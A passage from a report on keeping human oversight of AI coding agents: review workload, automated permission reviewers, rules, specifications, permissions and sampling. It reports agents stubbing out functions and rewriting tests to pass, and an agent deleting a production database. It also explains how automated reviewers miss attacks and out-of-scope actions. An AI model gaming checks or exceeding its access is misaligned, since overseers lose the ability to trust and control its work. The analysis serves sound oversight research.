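- **An existing test suite.** Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million individual checks. They are written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the code only once all of them passed on every platform.
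- **AI reviewers.** At least two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and their instructions told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that would have released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program.
- **Corrections to the process.** At one point, the agents got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner didn't repair these by hand. He gave the reviewers a rule for rejecting such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.
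- **A gradual release.** Merging the code did not send it to all users. Sumner was confident enough to commit to the new version but not yet to release it, and people could first try it in a preview.

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code had been running on it since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed.

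Careful reading might not have prevented those 19 faults. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One fault involved a line that updated a list and checked that the update had worked. Zig always performed the update, but the Rust compiler removed the line from the finished product, including the update. A person comparing the two versions could easily have approved the Rust version.

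Sumner's approval meets most of the definition of meaningful approval. He knew the program well, had the authority to refuse, and held the new version back for days because tests were failing. It is harder to say whether he would have caught a deliberately harmful change, since the tests check that Bun works but not whether the code does anything else.

His method also depended on advantages that a new tool usually lacks. Bun had an older version that defined the right behaviour and a huge set of tests written before the agents started. `archive_old_orders` has no older version, and its agent wrote six tests, none of which includes a refund. A company that cited the Bun port to justify approving such a tool unread would lack the safeguards the port relied on.

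### How much code reaches a reviewer

Sumner had to accept or refuse a million lines as a whole. A company whose agents write many small tools can let most of those tools run without human approval, because their risk is within the permitted limit.

Suppose a company has 200 agents, and each writes 10 tools a day of 150 lines each. Together they write 2,000 tools, or 300,000 lines, a day. The reading time depends on the share of tools that the system escalates to people.

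| Share escalated | Tools a day | Lines a day | Hours of reading | Reviewers, at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 15,000 | 37.5 | 19 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 150,000 | 375 | 188 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 300,000 | 750 | 375 |

A company with 200 busy agents could plausibly find enough reviewers at 5%, though it would be expensive. At 50%, it would need almost one reviewer per agent, so the sceptical argument would hold for that company.

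Both rates are realistic. NEXUS, the trigger described earlier, stopped 4% of the safe plans in its easier test and 46% in its harder one. Suppose that 1% of the company's tools, or 20 a day, are harmful, that NEXUS performs on tools as it did on those plans, and that every tool it stops goes to a person.

| | Rates from the easier test | Rates from the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tools stopped | 79 of 1,980 | 905 of 1,980 |
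| Harmful tools stopped | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Hours of reading a day | 37 | 345 |
| Harmful tools that run without review | 1 a day | 4 a day |

The tests contained only 25 and 35 safe plans, so these rates are rough. But they suggest that the number of false alarms affects the workload far more than reading speed does. An AI assistant that saves 40% of the reading time would reduce 345 hours to about 207, which is still far too many for most companies.

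A company can reach an escalation rate of 5% by raising the permitted risk until only 5% of tools exceed it. The review queue would then be manageable, but a larger number of harmful tools would run without review. A low escalation rate is therefore reassuring only if the company also checks a sample of the tools that were not escalated.

A safer way to shorten the queue is to give agents fewer permissions, such as a read-only database account, so that reviewers see only the tools that need more access.

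Approvals that expire add to the workload. If the company approves 100 tools a day for 30 days each, and a tenth of them stay in use, about 120 tools a day will need renewal after a year, more than the number of new tools in the queue. Reviewers could skip unchanged code, but they would need to check whether the data or the tool's environment had changed.

### Rules that require more human sign-off

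Some organisations have responded to problems with AI tools by asking for more human review. Amazon is the best-known example, although it disputes much of the story.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts Financial Times reporting that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one, customers could not check out for six hours. The newspaper also reported a new rule, described in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), that a more senior engineer would have to sign off on changes junior and mid-level engineers made with the help of AI.

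Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It also says only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is right, having a senior engineer read AI-written code would not have prevented any of the incidents.

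Other reports describe a broader rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, requiring two reviews and written documentation before each change went live. This could fit Amazon's denial if the rule applied to all changes, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Roytburg also cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

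Amazon confirms that its cloud division, AWS, began requiring peer review for access to live systems after a service interruption involving its AI coding tool Kiro. The company attributes such incidents to misconfigured access controls, which can cause trouble with any developer tool. The rule is closer to reviewing a tool's permissions than to reading its code, so the work it creates depends on how often someone needs access rather than how much code an agent writes.

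Requiring a second reader for every tool, by contrast, doubles the reading. In the example with 200 agents and 5% escalation, it would raise the daily total from 37.5 hours to 75. If only senior engineers may sign off, the extra work also falls on the people with the least time. The company that He and colleagues studied had no such rule, but when its reviewers' load doubled, they responded mostly with silent approvals. An organisation that demands more signatures without providing more time may get the same result. Limiting the extra review to 335 critical systems, as Amazon reportedly did, at least directs it to where mistakes do the most harm.

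### Approving a tool without reading it

The calculations so far are based on a reviewer reading every line of an escalated tool. Bodkin and colleagues come close to requiring this, since they call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They are writing about companies that use AI to develop more powerful AI, where a flaw in the training code can end up inside a model and may be impossible to detect.

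Yet even their proposed standard does not require anyone to read everything. An auditor would question the people responsible for a piece of work, which could consist of hundreds of separate code changes. Those people would have to answer without an AI's help. For each important aspect, including the design and how the software behaves, at least one of them would need to give an adequate explanation. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers do not yet know.

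The definition of a meaningful approval in the previous section requires even less knowledge of the code. The web shop's owner rejected version 1 of `archive_old_orders` without reading any Python. It would be strange to call that decision meaningless, because the owner only needed to understand that refund records were deleted.

Approving version 2 without reading it is harder to justify than rejecting a tool for one bad effect, because approval requires some confidence that there are no others. A trial run alone cannot provide that confidence, so the owner also relied on the database procedure and the nightly maximum, which limit the damage from any mistake that nobody has found.

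People accept many products without fully understanding them. A regulator can approve a medicine because trials show that it works and is reasonably safe, even if nobody fully understands how. Passengers board an aircraft without studying its design. Approving something based on evidence about its effects can therefore be responsible, but medicines and aircraft have protections that an AI-generated tool usually lacks.

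One difference is the amount of testing. A medicine goes through years of trials, and the manufacturer spreads the cost over many patients by selling them all the same product. An agent may write a tool for one shop in the afternoon, to be run that night.

Aircraft also come from engineers who understand them and answer for their mistakes, so passengers can skip the details. With an AI-generated tool, there may be no person who has ever understood the code. Rules for nuclear operators, medicine manufacturers and financial statements require qualified people to take responsibility. Bodkin and colleagues argue that those rules cover systems with well-understood principles, unlike today's AI models. This is less of a problem for a tool, which is ordinary code that a programmer could read given enough time.

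Software is also less predictable in cases that haven't been tested. If an aircraft wing holds under a heavy load, engineers can be fairly sure it will hold under a lighter one. A program that handles 48,000 orders correctly may still fail on the next one because its date is blank. Unlike a medicine in a trial, malicious code can also check whether it is being tested in a sandbox.

In other respects, tools are easier to control than medicines. An operator can block a tool's access to the refund table, whereas a doctor can't keep a pill from reaching the liver. The operator can also easily run the tool a thousand times on copies of the data, and can often restore a backup if something goes wrong.

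Whether a person can approve a tool without reading its code therefore depends on whether the tool's limits cover the worst it could do. In version 2 of `archive_old_orders`, the limits cover most of the danger. Limits would not be enough for a tool that calculates what the shop owes each customer and pays it automatically. A daily maximum would reduce the loss, but the tool could stay below it and still pay hundreds of customers the wrong amount. Someone would have to read the calculation or test it against cases with known answers, even if nobody read the rest of the code.

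## Ways to keep human judgement without reading every line

One way for a person to approve a tool responsibly without reading its code is to limit what the tool can do. There are several other ways, and each leaves the person with a different decision.

| Method | What a person still decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | What to ask for, and what to do when the reviewer keeps blocking | It can't apply restrictions that nobody stated |
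| Rules written in advance | Which actions may never happen | People avoid committing themselves |
| Approved plan or specification | What the tool should do | A correct tool can follow a wrong specification |
| Narrow permissions and reversible changes | How much damage is acceptable | A useful tool can do harm within its permissions, and some harm is permanent |
| Close reading of a random sample | Whether the tools are good enough overall | Rare harm seldom turns up in the sample |

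### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated reviewer. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation gives the order in which Claude Code decides on an action:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt.
2. It allows the agent to read files and to edit most files in the project folder.
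3. It sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for another way.

The reviewer starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything the filter flags goes to a slower check, in which the model reasons before it decides. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of them, while the full process blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, adding the slower check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

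The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the reviewer directly.

Anthropic also tells the reviewer to judge what a script would do, not just the command that starts it. If the agent writes `archive_old_orders` and runs it in the same session, the reviewer has the code, because writing the file was one of the agent's actions. In a new session a month later, the reviewer may have only the command. Even in the first session, the reviewer would probably miss that the script deletes refund records unless it also had an effects report like Caper's.

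Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. If there is nobody to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on, whereas earlier versions ended the process. This fallback brings in a person when the agent is stuck, which is not always when it is most dangerous, because an action that the reviewer wrongly allows doesn't count as a block.

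#### Anthropic's own results

Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in the experiment, and Anthropic also compared it with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

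These figures are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the second figure would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. However, the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo tested the reviewer again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the overall share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks Anthropic hadn't seen are the better evidence. Among these, the reviewer caught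 about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer would miss attacks in ordinary work.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack the agent. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the company's latest models, so we can learn little about the reviewer from this result. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, where an automated reviewer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%.

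#### Independent tests

Auto mode did much worse in the first independent evaluation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear boundaries, such as cleaning up old files. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope.

One reason was that 36.8% of changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files. Among the actions it did judge, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. An agent also writes tools by creating or editing files, so their code can enter the project without review, although running it should normally trigger a review.

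Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, a November 2026 follow-up by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, helps explain what went wrong. They gave the same requests to three products and recorded 143 actions that went too far. The products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of them. In 132 cases, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

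The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to one named user and one component. The reviewers judged the same actions again.

| Product | Excessive actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
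| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger reviewer models didn't have this effect. With a stronger model, Codex missed 82 of 84 excessive actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the slower check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked many more legitimate actions with the stronger model.

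When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. So a sentence from the user can do more to prevent excessive actions than a better model can. However, the researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user may forget something, and nobody has tested how well reviewers do with a statement that is partly wrong.

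Some mistakes remained even when the scope was stated. Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. Its reasons nearly always mentioned that the damage would be small, contained or reversible.

#### Can a model check another model's work?

An automated reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains this with a principle from statistics. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each overlook 10% of flaws. Only 1% of flaws get past both if their errors are independent, but 10% do if they overlook the same flaws. Two models from one family have similar designs and training, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal pull request, and it belongs to the same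 family as the model that writes code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025).

Using a model from another company may not solve the problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

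Song's own experiment gives some support for mixing models. It used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of Claude's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. This is a small study by a single author.

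Another reply is that current models may miss too few flaws for the overlap to matter much. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve models reviewed correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. They also rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones, so a person would have to sort out many false alarms.

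The scope experiment suggests that a better reply is to give the reviewer information that the agent lacked or ignored. Reviewers from three companies approved the same kinds of excessive action, mostly because nobody had told them the rule. A clear restriction from the user or a record of a trial run can correct such shared errors, even if the agent and the reviewer are the same model.

Anthropic still recommends that people using auto mode review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice applies to tools like `archive_old_orders`, which deletes live data every night. Anthropic also says that auto mode's 17% miss rate is arguably a regression for someone who already checks every action carefully.

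### Rules written in advance

A person could also state the boundaries once, before the agent starts, and let software apply them. This gives people time to decide without rushing, but they may not use it.

The August 2026 experiment by Yan, described earlier, compared this approach with two others. All 113 participants supervised an agent through the same simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. Those who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including access to private information.

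| Group | People | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.7% | 142 seconds |
| Model screened actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than people who approved each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between rule writers and the group with a model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because writing them also took time.

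The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask" rules, which only postpone the decision. The group faced 245 excessive actions in total.

| Rule that applied | Excessive actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

"Never" stopped every excessive action it covered, but it also blocked 11 actions that the task required. The task didn't require any private information, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything necessary there, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so it was reasonable not to forbid access entirely. Many later approved actions they had said beforehand the agent should never take. Their rules led to prompts for 56 such actions, and they approved 24.

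The experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved so many excessive actions when prompts did appear. It involved everyday errands with no real consequences, and Yan recruited some of the rules group separately to enlarge it, although the result was similar without them. Developers who write rules for a database might be more decisive.

The rules in this experiment were also very broad. "Never delete anything" would stop the web shop from clearing out old orders, so its owner might well choose "ask". The owner would find it much easier to commit to "Never delete a refund record", which also leaves little to interpret, like the scope statements in the experiment by Yang, Zhou and colleagues.

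Where a rule is stored also affects how reliable it is. In auto mode, a user can tell the agent "don't push", and the automated reviewer will block attempts to publish code. But Anthropic warns that this instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a permanent deny rule for users who need a guarantee. Even a deny rule can miss what happens inside a tool, so the best place for the shop owner's refund rule is the database itself.

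An AI model could help by drafting the rules. But Wang and colleagues cite a system in which model-written rules covered only about 71% of the necessary restrictions, so a person would still have to look for the missing ones.

### Approving a plan or a specification

A person can decide what a tool should do and leave the code to the agent. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan but doesn't edit the source code. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes or approve it. After approving it, they can choose to approve each edit or switch to auto mode. This seems to suit people, since they reject plans far more often than single commands.

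However, the plan doesn't restrict the agent. If the user switches to auto mode, the automated reviewer is the main check on any code that departs from the plan. The plan can also be too vague to help. For example, "Move orders older than two years to cloud storage" sounds sensible, but it also accurately describes version 1 of `archive_old_orders`.

A specification is a more precise list of conditions that the finished tool has to meet. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that an automated reviewer needs one from outside, because otherwise it can only compare the code with itself. For the shop's tool, a specification could begin with two conditions:

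1. Every order that the tool deletes is at least two years old.
2. Every order that the tool deletes has a complete copy in cloud storage.

A test can check these conditions only on particular orders, whereas a formal proof can establish them for every possible set of orders. The proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks every step. The owner would have to read the two conditions, but not the code or the proof. An AI agent could write both the code and the proof, since the program would reject a faulty proof.

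A proof can't show that the specification is right. A tool could provably meet both conditions and still delete 3,106 refund records, because neither condition mentions refunds. The owner could add a third condition, that each run leaves the refund records unchanged. But a tool that does nothing would meet all three, so the specification must also require that no old order without a refund remains in the shop after a successful run.

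A four-sentence specification is much easier to read than 150 lines of Python, and the owner doesn't need to be a programmer to understand it. It is harder to notice what the specification leaves out. An agent that writes both the specification and the code may leave the same thing out of both, so the conditions in the specification should start from the owner's own words.

A proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside the code. If its description of the database leaves out the setting that deletes refund records along with orders, the agent could "prove" the third condition for a tool that violates it. The owner would still need a trial run to check whether the description matches the real database.

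#### The case for no human code review

Some developers think people should stop reading AI-written code altogether. The best-known example is a team at StrongDM, which makes security software for managing access to computer systems. Two of the team's rules are that people must not write code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

McCarthy, the company's technology chief, argues that a change in the models made this possible. On long tasks, older models accumulated errors until the software collapsed. From late 2024, newer models began to build on correct work instead. Ordinary tests were still not enough, because agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

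To solve this, the team wrote scenarios that describe how a customer would use the software from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase to hide them from the agents writing the code. Models estimate what share of the runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy the customer. The team also built working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and four other services. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

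This position deserves to be taken seriously because reviewers overlook many flaws in code they have read, and no reader could work through thousands of situations an hour. A scenario in which a customer disputes a three-year-old refund would expose the fault in `archive_old_orders`, which someone reading the code could easily miss. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but highly effective. Willison, a programmer, visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations three months after its three members had started.

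But there is little evidence that the method produces safe software. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached customers or compare the results with those of a team that reviews its code. The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting if it adds $20,000 a month for each engineer.

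Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises further objections. Models both write the code and judge the results, so they may share blind spots. The agents also work towards a score that only approximates what customers want, so they can raise the score without meeting customers' needs. Always returning "true" was a crude example of this. When the software fails, there may be nobody who can explain why. The essay also predicts that engineers who no longer read code may lose the ability to find out, but gives no evidence that this has happened.

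It also isn't clear who would be responsible for a failure. No industry standard defines a good enough score, so a customer who learns that the software passed 98% of its scenarios can't tell whether that is enough.

#### Who can say what was intended?

Wang and colleagues argue for keeping humans involved because intent can only come from a person. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out a lot of information that no model, however capable, can supply. They cite research in which letting agents ask the user questions improved their success by up to 74%.

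They also cite industry practice. None of the 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that auto mode is the default in Claude Code.

Like Wang and colleagues, StrongDM leaves it to people to define what the software should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter. Wang and colleagues differ from McCarthy mainly in thinking that people can't state all of this before the work starts, because new goals and circumstances come up along the way.

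The results of Yang, Zhou and colleagues partly support each side. Reviewers failed when the user had left out a rule, but once the rule was included, the agents followed it without anyone approving each action. In the web shop, the owner said that the refund history must stay, so a scenario could have tested that rule. The owner could not have given a similar rule for warranties, because the shop hadn't started selling them.

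### Narrow permissions and reversible changes

Limiting the damage a tool can do helps protect wishes that nobody thought to state. By setting narrow permissions, a person decides how much harm would be tolerable without having to foresee how it might happen. For example, a tool with a read-only account can't delete warranty records, even if the warranty table didn't exist when the owner approved the tool.

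Willison prefers this approach for agents in general. When auto mode became the default, he agreed it was better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He gives the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a program that steals data. He doubts that any automated reviewer could prevent this, whereas an agent without access to sensitive data can't leak it.

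Wang and colleagues describe how an agent from the software company Replit, working without such limits, deleted a production database during development work in July 2025. It could do this because its configuration let it write to production systems. They also found no product with a principled way to reduce permissions after users had widened them, which is another reason to give each approval an expiry date.

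Narrow permissions can't prevent a tool from misusing the access it needs. Version 2 of `archive_old_orders` has to delete some orders, so it could delete the wrong ones. If its changes are reversible, the owner can judge the results. For example, the tool could hide old orders from the shop, and the database could delete them 30 days later.

This only works if someone notices the damage in time. Suppose customers dispute old refunds at random, once every ten days on average, and the first dispute reveals that records are missing. The chance that nobody notices within t days is e^(−t/10). With the shop's 14-day backups, that is about 25%, and with a 30-day delay it is about 5%. If disputes come only once every 100 days, the chances are 87% and 74%, so the longer delay hardly helps.

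A delay also can't undo a leak. The user may not have wanted an action even if it can be undone. Codex's reviewer overlooked this when it approved poorly authorised actions because they seemed reversible.

### Close reading of a random sample

An organisation can also have experts read a small sample of tools carefully and use the results to judge the rest. It should choose the sample at random after the agents have finished the tools, so that the sample represents ordinary work.

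Let p be the share of tools that are harmful, d the chance that a reader recognises a harmful tool, and n the number of tools in the sample. The chance of finding at least one harmful tool is

1 − (1 − p × d)^n.

Suppose readers recognise half of the harmful tools, which is roughly how well developers did in the earlier experiment when they were told to look for security flaws. Reading 100 tools would take the readers 37.5 hours, as calculated earlier.

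| Share of tools that are harmful | Chance of finding one in 100 tools | Chance of finding one in 1,000 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

Reviewing a sample of the tools is a good way to find common faults. If a tenth of the tools delete data after an incomplete upload, people who read a sample of 100 will almost certainly find the fault, and the organisation can then change the agents' instructions or add an automatic check for all tools. But if only one tool in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 will probably include no harmful tools, so finding none doesn't show that all the tools are safe.

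Rare harm can still be expensive. If one tool in 10,000 causes a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $1,000 per tool, the same as for a 1% chance of losing $100,000. Yet a random sample of 100 tools has only about a 1% chance of including a tool that causes the $10 million loss.

Sampling also prevents very little harm directly. At the company whose agents write 2,000 tools a day, 20 of them harmful, a daily sample of 100 would contain about one harmful tool. Readers recognise a harmful tool half the time, so over two days they would stop one out of 40 on average.

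The company could do better by reading more of the tools that can do serious damage. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 tools can delete data or send it elsewhere, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. If readers take 80 tools from this group and 20 from the rest, they will see more than six harmful tools a day and recognise about three. The 20 ordinary tools are still worth reading, because readers could find dangerous tools that the company has put in the wrong group. But at these rates, they would recognise a harmful tool in that group only about once every 45 days.
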